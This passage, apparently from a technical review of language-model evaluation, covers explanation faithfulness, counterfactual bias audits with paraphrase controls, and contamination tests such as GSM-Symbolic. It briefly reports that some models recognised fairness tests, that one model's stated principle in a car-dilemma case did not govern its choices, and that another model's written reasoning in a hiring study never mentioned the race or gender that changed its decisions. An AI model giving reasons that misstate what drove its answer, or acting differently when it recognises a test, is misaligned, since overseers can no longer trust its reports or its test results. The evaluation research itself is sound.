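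Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, developed the idea further. They left half of each training batch intact and masked a random share, from none to all, of each remaining example. Over 16 datasets they found no loss of ordinary accuracy, though training took longer and was sometimes unstable on two artificial datasets. They also found that when every word was masked, leaving only the length of the text as information, models without masked training did worse than always guessing the most common label, which a sensible model should at least match.

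Madsen and colleagues also tested whether masked inputs had become familiar to the model by comparing its internal activity on masked test inputs with its activity on validation data. This statistical test can detect unfamiliar inputs but cannot prove that inputs are familiar. Their method also relies on models trained to fill in blanks, such as RoBERTa, whereas most current chat models were trained to predict the next token.

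Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that two models can treat every real input identically and get very different scores. They modified a film-review classifier so that it responded differently to masked text, but kept its predictions and explanations on intact reviews the same. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for one explanation method. For words highlighted at random, it rose from 0.01 to 0.65, which was higher than any real explanation method scored on the unmodified classifier. They made this change deliberately, so the result isn't evidence that ordinary models behave this way.

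### Replacing words with generated text

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that unnatural text may cause large language models to refuse or behave in other unwarranted ways, and that the models may answer from stored knowledge instead of the input. A model that learned the capital of France in training will probably still give it after evaluators mask the sentence that states it. The unchanged answer could make an explanation that correctly cites the sentence look wrong, or it could show that the model never used the sentence.

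*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* replaces words with fluent text instead of blanks. An explanation method picks the 10% of tokens in a sentence that it ranks as most important to a model's answer, and a second language model, the editor, rewrites them to try to change that answer. If the answer stays the same, the editor gets another 10%, up to half the sentence. The fewer tokens the editor needs, the more faithful the explanation method is judged to be.

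To check that the rewritten text was familiar, the study measured how improbable the first model found 200 original sentences and set a threshold that only the most improbable 1% exceeded. It counted anything above the threshold as out-of-distribution for that model. On film-review sentences, with three explanation methods, the off-the-shelf Gemma-it gave these results:

| Replacement | Share of inputs out-of-distribution for the model |
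|---|---|
| Rewriting by one of three editors | 1.3–10.9% |
| Erasing the tokens | 19.9–81.4% |
| Making attention ignore the tokens | 62.6–80.9% |
| A mask token | 93.3–98.5% |

For a version of Gemma fine-tuned on the same kind of sentence, the share never exceeded 2.3% with any replacement. Fine-tuning may have made the model robust to masks. But the study also cites evidence that fine-tuning weakens the general knowledge of language that this kind of detector relies on, so the detector may have missed the strange inputs. The rankings of explanation methods suggest some real robustness, because they agreed well across all the replacements for the fine-tuned model. For the off-the-shelf model, they agreed only when an editor wrote the replacements.

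Generated text takes more work to produce, and the editor may succeed by exploiting a shortcut in the first model. Replacing a word also tests something different from deleting it. Deleting "wonderful" from a review removes evidence, while changing it to "dreadful" adds evidence for the opposite answer. The differences between explanation methods were small for the off-the-shelf model. With one editor, the best method on film reviews needed to change 40.8% of the tokens on average, compared with 44.8% for random choice, and on news articles no method consistently beat random choice. The study covers only classification.

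### Counterfactuals from real records

Evaluators can look for pairs of existing inputs that differ only slightly, instead of writing new ones. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this with seven datasets of structured records, including heart-disease patients, employees and moral dilemmas involving a self-driving car. They turned each record into a short description and paired it with another record that differed in at most two features, producing 7,000 pairs.

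They were testing the explanations that language models give in their own words, not ratings of individual tokens. A model answered a question about the first record and explained its answer. Other models then predicted how it would answer for the second record, once with the explanation and once without. If accuracy is a₀ without the explanation and a₁ with it, the score is

Normalized Simulatability Gain = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀),

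which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. An explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% scores 30%.

All 18 models had positive average scores, from 11.0% to 36.5%, but explanations written by unrelated models that had given the same answer were nearly as useful. For the GPT-5 family, the score was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with other models' explanations. Most of the benefit seems to come from having any sensible explanation, and only a few points from information a model has about itself.

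Some explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. This reversal is good evidence that the stated principle did not govern the model's choices, and the evidence doesn't depend on how the model handles strange text.

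Evaluators who use real records can test only the features that somebody recorded, in the combinations that occur. When two records differ in two features, a changed answer doesn't show which one mattered. Editing a single fact and using a paraphrase as a control addresses this problem more directly. Mayne and colleagues' main results also cover only yes-or-no-style choices.

The records are plausible but not a representative sample of what people ask language models. One dataset contains 1994 American census data, and the researchers balanced the pairs to include different correct answers. They also saw occasional signs of evaluation awareness, so drawing inputs from real data did not make the prompts look like ordinary use.

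### From feature use to performance

Sufficiency and Comprehensiveness, the scores for word importance, cannot measure how well a model performs because their formulas leave out the correct answer. They compare the model's confidence in its own prediction before and after a change to the input. If the bank's classifier wrongly sends every overdraft complaint to the mortgage team because of the word "overdraft", an explanation that marks "overdraft" could still get excellent scores.

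Accuracy on masked inputs does use the correct answer, but it can rise while accuracy in ordinary use falls. Counterfactual Training greatly improved accuracy on masked text but slightly lowered average accuracy on intact text. Accuracy on masked queries could therefore mislead a bank choosing between the two versions, just as the half-garbled test set could.

A deletion test is more useful for deciding what to examine next. If masking suggests that the classifier relies on the word "overdraft", the bank can collect real complaints that describe an overdraft without using the word, such as "you charged me for going below zero", and check where the classifier sends them. Those results, together with how often customers write that way, would show whether the reliance causes errors in deployment.

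## Experiments that change one fact in a prompt

In counterfactual prompting, evaluators change one fact in a prompt, often a patient's gender or a job applicant's name, and attribute any change in the language model's output to that fact. The edited prompt is usually one that somebody could really send, unlike a prompt with masked words.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) follows this reasoning. The study asked models to rate how urgently emergency patients needed care, then repeated each case with an extra block of text giving one detail, such as the patient's insurance or housing. The prompt told the models to ignore such details. The study also switched off random sampling, so it attributed any change in the rating to the added detail. But the original cases had no extra block, so even a block containing something irrelevant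 might have changed some ratings.

### Why one edit changes several things

Yang and colleagues, who recommend the paraphrase control, argue that every edit of this kind is a compound treatment because it changes both the fact of interest and the words that express it. Changing "man" to "woman" in a case description changes the patient's gender, but it also introduces a word that appears in different contexts in the training data and perhaps has a different number of tokens. The edit can also make the case less plausible, for example if the patient has severe haemophilia, which is much rarer in women than in men.

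Evaluators can also change the same fact in several ways. To change a patient's gender, they can edit the line that states it, swap the pronouns or replace the first name, and each edit may shift the output by a different amount. "The effect of gender" has a single value only if all these edits affect the output equally. Evaluators could limit their claim to one exact wording, or repeat the edit in many wordings and check that the effect is stable. Yang and colleagues instead use the paraphrase control.

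The researchers calculate what share of the tokens an edit changed, then have GPT-5.2 paraphrase the original prompt while changing about the same share. In one patient's message about arm pain after sneezing, the gender swap changed 1 of 58 tokens, so the paraphrase also changed one, turning a "somewhat intense ache" into a "fairly intense ache".

The matching matters because larger rewordings change more answers. When paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, changed its advice on whether patients could look after themselves at home in 6% of cases. When paraphrases changed 60% of the tokens, the model changed its advice in 14% of cases.

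### Flip rate and Jensen-Shannon divergence

The simplest measure of change is the flip rate, the share of prompts for which the model gives a different answer after the edit. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) uses the probabilities behind the answers. If P and Q are the model's probabilities before and after the edit, and M is the average of the two, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

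where each sum runs over the possible answers. JSD is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. Here are two invented edits to a yes-or-no question:

| Edit | Probability of "yes" before | Probability of "yes" after | Answer flips? | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 85% | no | 0.021 |
| Second | 55% | 45% | yes | 0.007 |

Both edits lower the probability of "yes" by ten points. The flip rate counts only the second, because it crosses 50%. JSD reflects both changes, but is about three times as large for the first because the model started out nearly certain.

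To test an edit, Yang and colleagues subtract the JSD under the paraphrase from the JSD under the edit for each prompt, then check whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain. In simulations with effects of known size, JSD reliably detected moderate effects that the flip rate almost always missed.

### Gender swaps in medical questions

Yang and colleagues first tried the control on 919 case descriptions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, after removing questions where gender was clinically relevant. They tested two models derived from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

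| Model | Answers flipped by gender swap | Answers flipped by paraphrase | JSD, gender swap | JSD, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.101 | 0.096 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.041 | 0.032 |

For the smaller model, the difference in flips is about 7 cases out of 919, well within chance. Without the paraphrases, an evaluator might have reported that a patient's gender changes one diagnosis in seven. The larger model was steadier overall but showed a small gender effect beyond the effect of paraphrasing on both measures (p = 0.038 for flips and 0.016 for JSD).

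They then returned to a published result from *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which had tested whether details that should not matter clinically affect language models and human readers in the same way. The dataset contains 800 texts based on 200 cases. Some versions swapped or removed the patient's gender, and others made the patient sound unsure ("maybe", "sort of") or more expressive ("wow", "really"). Others turned the case into a simulated conversation with a doctor, or a summary of that conversation. Four models and 36 medical students answered three yes-or-no questions about each text: whether the patient could manage at home, should come in for a visit, and needed resources such as a lab test. No student saw two versions of the same case.

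Gourabathina and colleagues measured stability with mutual information, which is how much the answer to the original text reveals about the answer to the altered one. Under the gender and style edits, the students' answers had higher mutual information than the models' did in nearly every comparison, and the researchers concluded that these edits influence models more than people. The format changes showed the opposite pattern. Students who read summaries recommended self-management over 30% more often, while the models' average recommendations barely changed.

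The comparison with humans is valuable, but mutual information is a poor measure for it. A model that orders a lab test for every patient never changes its answer, yet it scores zero because knowing its first answer doesn't make its second any easier to predict. A model that says yes in 99 of 100 cases and never changes its answer to a case can score at most 0.08 bits, while an equally consistent reader who says yes half the time scores 1 bit. The models in MedPerturb recommended self-management for almost no patients and extra resources for almost all of them. Part of the gap between models and students may therefore reflect how lopsided the models' answers were rather than how unstable they were.

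Yang and colleagues reran the gender and style edits on 100 cases with Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, this time comparing them with matched paraphrases. They ran 120 tests, one for each combination of four edits, three questions, five measures and two models. Five were significant after correction for multiple testing, all for the expressive-language edit on the 8B model. That edit flipped the model's answer to the self-management question 17 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on any question.

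The matching worked well for the gender edits but often failed for the style edits, which typically changed more than half as many tokens as the original message contained. The paraphrases that missed their target changed too few tokens, which makes an edit's effect look larger by comparison. The null results for unsure language are therefore fairly reliable, but the positive results for expressive language are a little less reliable than they look.

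Repeating the original prompt would have been a weaker control than paraphrasing it. With random sampling, a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed answers by more than this noise. Only 2 of those 14 changes were also larger than the changes from paraphrasing. The two tests use different statistics, which may account for some of the difference.

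Yang and colleagues didn't test human readers, so models may still be less stable than medical students. Their results are mainly evidence against the idea that the models were reacting to gender in particular, but with only 100 cases, they can't rule out a small gender effect.

### Q-Pain and the direction of a change

In 2021 Logé and colleagues introduced Q-Pain, a set of 50 descriptions of patients in pain, and reported that GPT-2 Large, a small model even then, denied treatment at different rates to different groups. Of 28 comparisons between combinations of race and gender, 7 showed significant differences, and Asian men fared worst. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment and found 5 significant differences. In 4 of the 5, the corresponding paraphrase also significantly changed the probability of denial.

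This doesn't show that the racial differences were only sensitivity to wording, because two effects can both be significant even when one is larger. In a second analysis, Yang and colleagues compared the two effects directly. GPT-2 Large's tendency to deny treatment to Asian patients more often than White patients was no longer significant when measured against matched paraphrases (p = 0.427), and two newer models showed no racial effect.

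The direction in which a model's answers change is often more informative than how much they change. If a model is merely sensitive to wording, its answers should move both ways about equally often and largely cancel out. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave models 24,024 pairs of job applications that were identical except for a distinctively Black or White name. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, treated the two applications differently in 1,396 pairs, a flip rate of 5.8%. It favoured the White name in 953 of them and the Black name in 443, a net gap of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs.

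Yang and colleagues found a clear directional effect in Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They took biographies of professors and nurses, swapped the gendered words and asked two Qwen3 models which profession each person had. They then fitted

Δ = β d + ε,

where Δ is the change in the log-odds of "professor" relative to the paraphrased biography, d is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, and ε is everything else that moved the answer. The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of "professor" divided by the probability of "nurse". Over 4,472 biographies, β was −0.52 for the 8-billion-parameter model and −0.49 for the 32-billion one, far beyond anything chance would produce.

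If a model gave the two professions equal probability, a shift of −0.5 would cut the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. But the models nearly always gave one profession almost all the probability, so the gender swap flipped only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did. This bias would rarely show in a service that printed only the chosen profession, but it could show much more often in one that ranked people by the underlying score.

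Direction also matters in Yang and colleagues' re-analysis of DiscrimEval, a 2023 set of yes-or-no decisions about people by Tamkin and colleagues. Describing a person as Black instead of white raised Llama 3.1 70B's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, twice the size of the effect in Bias-in-Bios. Yet none of the 14 demographic contrasts tested, including this one, passed the paraphrase control. The tests compared only the size of the changes in answers, so paraphrases that raise the log-odds as often as they lower them could match the race edit without favouring either group. Yang and colleagues say that their regression fits this design less directly, but until someone runs a directional test, the null result is weak evidence that the model treats the groups alike.

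An effect can also remain after comparison with a control. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) inserted one word into otherwise identical inputs for a selection task and measured the change in F1, a common accuracy score. Averaged over five models, "Black" raised F1 by 0.102 and "White" by 0.025, while the placebo "standing" in the same position lowered it by 0.008. One placebo word is a weak control, but the result is some evidence against the idea that any inserted word would have had the same effect.

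### What a paraphrase control leaves open

The control separates the effect of changing one fact from general sensitivity to wording. It doesn't show that any of the prompts resemble those a model receives in deployment. MedQA consists of exam questions, and GPT-5.2's rewording of a patient's message may not resemble anything a patient would write. The original, the gender swap and the paraphrase could all be equally unlike real prompts.

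A paraphrase may also change the meaning slightly. In a medical case, a careful reader could take "fairly intense" and "somewhat intense" to mean different levels of severity. Yang and colleagues point out that these changes in meaning increase the measured effect of the paraphrase control, which makes their tests more conservative. JSD also requires the model's token probabilities, which some companies do not release, and it does not suit open-ended answers.

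A model that changes 14% of its diagnoses after a harmless rewording has a real fault. Suppose the bank finds that changing the customer's first name alters its assistant's decision on a fee refund in 6% of cases, and that rewording the request also alters it in 6%. The bank has no evidence of bias against particular names, but some customers are losing refunds because of how they phrased their request.

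That fault can also affect some groups more than others. Gourabathina and colleagues chose their style edits partly because earlier research linked such language with under-represented patients. If a model gives worse advice to people who write "I think" and "sort of", those patients are worse off even if any other equally large change to their messages would have made the advice just as bad. The paraphrase is the right comparison for an evaluator who wants to know why a model changed its answer, but a hospital that wants to know which patients the model serves badly needs the error rates on messages its patients actually write.

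### Biases that a few test sentences miss

One-fact tests can also miss a bias, for instance because they cover too few sentences. *Double Perturbation* first creates a set of similar sentences from each test sentence by replacing a few words with others to which a language model assigns high probability. It then swaps the word of interest, such as "he" for "she", in every sentence in the set and averages the change in the classifier's prediction. This average revealed biases that the original sentences had not shown.

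The same method can search for the worst neighbour instead of taking an average. It was applied to sentiment classifiers trained to resist swaps of synonyms such as "film" and "movie". For about 96% of test sentences, the search found a neighbour, usually only one or two words different from the original, where such a swap still changed the classifier's verdict. These inputs are adversarial, so the 96% does not measure how often the classifiers fail in real use.

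### Bias that appears only in realistic prompts

Tests can also miss bias when their prompts lack realistic details. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added details that an employer's prompt might contain to two existing tests of hiring bias. One of the tests used real résumés from information-technology workers, with names and pronouns changed to suggest a Black or White, male or female applicant. The model acted as a screening agent and answered yes or no to whether the applicant should get an interview. Every prompt also included one of four instructions not to discriminate, and the main results average over all four.

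In the bare prompts, four open models showed racial gaps in interview rates of about 2 percentage points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added the name of a company, its locations and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With text from Meta's page, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black applicants. Three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. When the commercial models had to write brief reasoning before answering, the gap disappeared, but it returned when the prompt included an instruction to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. The largest gap in any condition was 12 points. Where bias appeared, it favoured Black over White applicants and women over men.

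Karvonen and Marks found gaps of similar size after deleting language from the prompt that might have caused the preference, a passage from Meta's careers page about welcoming people from varied backgrounds. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned either.

Karvonen and Marks tested whether race was responsible by changing the models' internal activity instead of using a paraphrase control. They used a separate synthetic dataset to measure how each open model's activity differed between prompts about Black and White people, then neutralised that difference while the model read the résumés. The gaps fell below 2.5 points and usually below 1. The intervention also reduced the bias when the résumés signalled race through membership of a college's alumni network instead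 of a name. Together with the consistent direction of the gaps, this is good evidence that the models were responding to race and not just to the wording of particular names.

The added context also made models more selective, which may explain some of the increase. Mistral accepted 87% of applicants in the bare setting and 40% in the realistic one. The same preference between groups produces a smaller gap when a model accepts nearly everyone. A shift in log-odds that opens an 11-point gap around a 40% acceptance rate would open a gap of roughly 5 points around 87%. The bare prompts gave a gap of only about 2 points, so the acceptance rate probably isn't the whole explanation. Even a partial effect would be a good reason to test at the acceptance rate an employer actually uses.

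Bare prompts are unusual in deployment, but Karvonen and Marks describe realistic prompts as "out-of-distribution", apparently because they differ from the standard tests. Even the realistic prompts only partly resembled real screening, since they typically lacked a detailed job description.

Other hiring tests suggest that the direction of bias depends on the model and the setting. Gao and colleagues used real job postings but gave models only basic details such as the firm, job title and location. Their 13 models from 2024 onwards showed either no significant racial gap or a preference for Black names of up to 3 points. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés in a Singaporean setting. The résumés still included details such as languages and hobbies, and the models favoured résumés with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian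 men.

The format of the question can produce a gap by itself. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that forcing models to choose between two résumés created a large but spurious difference in selection rates, caused by the format and the order of the résumés. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, avoided forced choices by letting models rank applicants as equal. When four applications were identical except for names suggesting different races, five recent models ranked them equal every time, and they also did so when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Employers rarely receive four applications this similar, and when asked to say in their own words what such requests were for, the models identified a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time.

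Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also hid the comparison among applicants of varying quality, and model responses then identified the bias test unprompted only 2% of the time. The study still found no racial or gender difference in hiring, lending or medical triage that remained after correction for multiple testing. This is reassuring about the newer models, but the study used minimal prompts, so it doesn't settle whether the bias that Karvonen and Marks found would return if the prompt included a company description and a limit on interviews. Testing this would require making the same name swaps inside employers' full prompts, with a matched rewording of each.

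## Altered benchmarks and what their score drops show

Evaluators also alter test questions to find out whether a model has memorised them. Developers train language models on large parts of the web, where the questions of popular benchmarks often appear with their answers. If a question was in the training data, a model may get it right without being able to solve similar ones, a problem researchers call contamination. If evaluators change the names and numbers in the question, the memorised answer is wrong but the method still works. A lower score on the altered questions may therefore be a sign of memorisation, but it may also mean that they are harder than the originals.

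### One hundred school problems, fifty versions of each

GSM8K is a benchmark of more than 8,000 school arithmetic word problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates. In one original problem, a woman gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew, then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys. The model has to work out how many balls were in the tube (14). The template keeps the story but draws new names and numbers from set ranges. Fifty versions of each problem gave 5,000 new problems, grouped into 50 tests of 100.

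They tested 25 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. They also made some problems longer. One problem asks for the price of a phone call that becomes cheaper after 10 minutes. The first extra clause adds another price cut after 25 minutes, and the second adds a discount on large bills. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | One extra clause | Two extra clauses |
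|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0 | 82.5 | 75.8 | 53.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 |

In the published results, 22 of the 25 models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals. Scores also varied across the 50 tests, by about 15 points for Phi-3.5-mini. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers.

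Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation for the drop. They also hypothesised that the models of the time could not reason logically and instead tried to reproduce the steps of solutions in their training data. o1-preview's scores fit this hypothesis poorly, because they barely changed as the problems grew longer.

### Drops that chance could produce

Each model's original score comes from only 100 problems. If a model gets 88 of 100 right, a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on problems of that kind runs from about 80% to 93%. Phi-3.5-mini's 82.1% on the new versions falls inside that interval.

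Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the 50 new scores with the original score as if the original were exact, and found that most of the drops they examined were significant. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2024) describes a test that allows for chance in both scores. Under this test, only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. A joint test gave weak evidence of a general drop, with p = 0.047 for one set of seven models and 0.078 for another.

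Two of the critique's four significant results, those for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b, are doubtful. For these and three other models in the published results, the basic model and the version trained to follow instructions have exactly the same average and spread on the new problems, which looks like a copying mistake. When other researchers later reran the test, Gemma-7b's drop shrank from 24.4 points to 0.3, and Llama3-8b's gain of 13.6 points became a loss of 7.6. They may have used different releases of the models, so a copying mistake is likely but not certain.

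The critique also gives a simple explanation for another of the original findings, that scores varied more as problems got longer. If a model gets each of n questions right independently with probability p, the variance of its total score is n p (1 − p). On a 100-question test, the standard deviation is 3 questions at 90% accuracy and 5 at 50%. A model whose accuracy falls towards 50% will therefore have more variable scores, however it solves the problems.

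Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. They argue that an ideal reasoner that solves a problem once should solve it every time the names are changed. They therefore count any variation as evidence against ideal reasoning, whether or not the average score drops. This is a reasonable test of consistency, but people also make slips, such as miscopying numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues expect such slips to be very rare on school problems, but report no human scores to support this.

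### Twenty models tested again

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the 25 models on the same problems. They left out OpenAI's four models for cost and technical reasons, and a Microsoft model because they could not get it to run. The 20 models they tested were all open, with at most 27 billion parameters. They added no newer models, so their 2026 analysis covers only models from 2024 or earlier.

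For each AI model they fitted a statistical model of this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bV + uₜ,

where p is the probability of a correct answer, V is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version, and uₜ is an adjustment for template t. Statisticians call this a mixed model because it combines an effect that is the same for every template, b, with adjustments that vary at random between templates. The adjustments matter because some problems are much harder than others, and 50 versions of one problem are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. The quantity eᵇ is an odds ratio. A value of 0.5 means that changing the names and numbers halves the odds of a correct answer. To judge significance, the researchers refitted the model 2,000 times, each time on a random selection of templates.

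The change in score was significant at the 5% level for 8 of the 20 models. After a correction for running 20 tests, only the drop for phi-2, a small Microsoft model, remained significant. Its accuracy fell from 60% on the originals to 39.7% on the new versions.

The models without a statistically significant drop may still have been affected. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the new versions, and the average loss across all 20 was 5.3 points. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 7.1 points, yet its drop was not significant. For the largest model, gemma-2-27b-it, the 95% interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.14 to 1.81, which is consistent with either a severe drop or a considerable gain. A hundred original problems are too few to detect a moderate drop in a single model. The fact that 19 models scored lower is better evidence of a real drop, but all the models were tested on the same 100 originals.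 If those problems happened to be unusually easy, that could have contributed to all 19 drops.

### Digit load

The new versions also contained larger numbers. The ICLR Blogposts critique had already pointed out that the toy problem's template draws the total from between 100 and 500, so it can never produce the original total of 62. Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the numbers close to the originals and wrote that "overall, the range of numbers does not increase significantly." They based this on the number of digits in the answers, though they did find more three-digit answers in the new set.

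Długosz and colleagues compared the whole numbers in the questions instead, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (K-S) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The statistic was 0.12, which means that the share of numbers at or below some cut-off was 12 percentage points higher in the originals than in the new versions. A gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand.

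To measure the numbers in each problem, they added up base-10 logarithms:

γ = Σ log₁₀ n,

where n runs over the whole numbers written as digits in the question. This digit load rises by 1 whenever one of the numbers becomes ten times as large. The calculation for the toy problem and one of its new versions is as follows:

| | Blocks | Stuffed animals | Rings | Total | Digit load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
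| Original | 31 (1.49) | 8 (0.90) | 9 (0.95) | 62 (1.79) | 5.14 |
| New version | 71 (1.85) | 47 (1.67) | 30 (1.48) | 238 (2.38) | 7.38 |

The story and steps are the same, but the load is 2.24 higher. For Phi-3.5-mini, each extra unit of load multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.74, so an increase of 2.24 roughly halves them. An 87% chance of a correct answer would fall to about 77%.

Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1's wrong answer to this new version involved mistakes in both arithmetic and setting up the problem. It added 71, 47 and 30 to get 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted the total of 238 from 158, got −80 and said that the question contained an error.

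The measure is crude. It ignores fractions, decimals and numbers written as words, and it doesn't distinguish an addition from a long division.

### Drops that remain after the correction

Długosz and colleagues next added digit load to the mixed model for the eight AI models with significant drops.

| Model | Originals | New versions | Odds ratio | Odds ratio with digit load controlled | Still significant? |
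|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 | yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.59 | no |
| gemma-2b | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.49 | no |
| gemma-2-9b | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 | yes |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.49 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.45 | yes |
| gemma-7b-it | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.58 | no |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 | no |

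Four of the eight drops were no longer significant after controlling for number size, but number size didn't fully explain them. Measured in log-odds, it accounts for about half of Phi-3.5-mini's drop and less than a fifth of gemma-2b's, whose p-value rose only from 0.030 to 0.081. Of the four drops that stayed significant, only phi-2's is still significant after correcting for multiple tests.

A second experiment changed the eight worked examples at the start of each prompt. In two of the four new formats, the model wrote a short Python program and a computer did the calculation. With the simpler of these formats, phi-2 scored 63% on the originals and 66.6% on the new versions, so its 20-point drop disappeared. This is consistent with weak arithmetic causing the drop, although writing a program may also help a model keep track of which number belongs to which object.

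For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the drop was significant only with the original examples, and larger numbers didn't account for it. Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation except that these two models had learned patterns from their training data. Mirzadeh and colleagues' check on a related model, Gemma2-9b-it, also suggests that arithmetic was only part of the problem. They extracted the calculations from its answers and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. If a problem takes three independent steps, the difference in these error rates would lower the score by less than 2 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported a drop of 7.9 points, and Długosz and colleagues found one of 3.4.

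Changing the wording could affect scores more than changing names or numbers. Llama-3-8B solved 55% of the original problems with the standard worked examples and 21% when the examples phrased the same solutions differently. In the second case, it often failed because it returned an empty answer. Evaluators would therefore need a paraphrase control here too before attributing the model's 7.6-point drop to new numbers.

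Every new problem was plausible as a school exercise, but the new set had larger numbers overall than the original, so it was not a representative test set. The evaluators could have found this shift before running any model by comparing the numbers in the two sets, and reduced it by choosing ranges around the original values. Reweighting the finished test would help less, because some templates cannot produce numbers as small as the originals.

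Neither set was a sample of what people ask a deployed model, and the larger numbers may be closer to some real uses. A bank's customers ask about balances and fees, so an assistant that can reliably add 8 and 9 but not 71 and 47 would serve them badly.

### Irrelevant clauses

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added a clause that should not change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The correct total is 190. Llama3-8B and o1-mini both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

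These drops were much larger than those from new names and numbers. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80.7% on the ordinary new versions to 18.0%, GPT-4o's from 94.9% to 63.1%, and o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%. The ICLR Blogposts critique reports that all 25 models did significantly worse on these questions than on the originals, so chance is not a good explanation. The ordinary new versions also had larger numbers, so those are not a good explanation either. Długosz and colleagues did not retest this part of the benchmark, so their criticisms of the main result don't apply to it.

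Some of the clauses were less obviously irrelevant than the one about the kiwis. Another problem describes buying ten loaves at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each, then asks how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60. Both o1 models answered $39, the difference in cost between the loaves and muffins left after the donation. A careful person might read the question the same way, because school problems rarely mention a fact that the solution doesn't need. Testing people on the same problems would show how many of the errors came from ambiguous questions.

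In one respect, these problems resemble real requests more closely than the originals do, because people often include details that don't matter, such as where they were when they noticed a bank charge. A model that uses every number it reads in a calculation would make mistakes in ordinary use. But the researchers chose clauses that seemed relevant, and customers usually don't try to mislead the model, so the score drop probably exaggerates the problem. A bank could measure the problem by sorting real queries by whether they contain an unnecessary number.

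### Familiar tasks with a changed rule

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of a task rather than just its names and numbers. They reasoned that a model that had learned a general procedure for addition should add about as well in base 9 as in base 10. In base 9, the digits stop at 8 and a carry stands for nine instead of ten, so 35 + 48 is 84, not 83.

They built 11 tasks on this principle and called them counterfactual, meaning that a rule was changed rather than a fact. Others included running programs in an imaginary version of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero, judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and finding chords on a guitar with altered tuning.

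A model might fail such a task because it ignored or misunderstood the new rule. To check this, Wu and colleagues asked a much easier question that depended on the same rule. For base 9, they asked which whole number comes after a given one, so a model that understood the rule should answer 10 when given 8. GPT-4 usually passed these checks. The other models, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and a version of PaLM-2, passed less consistently, which makes their failures on the main tasks harder to interpret.

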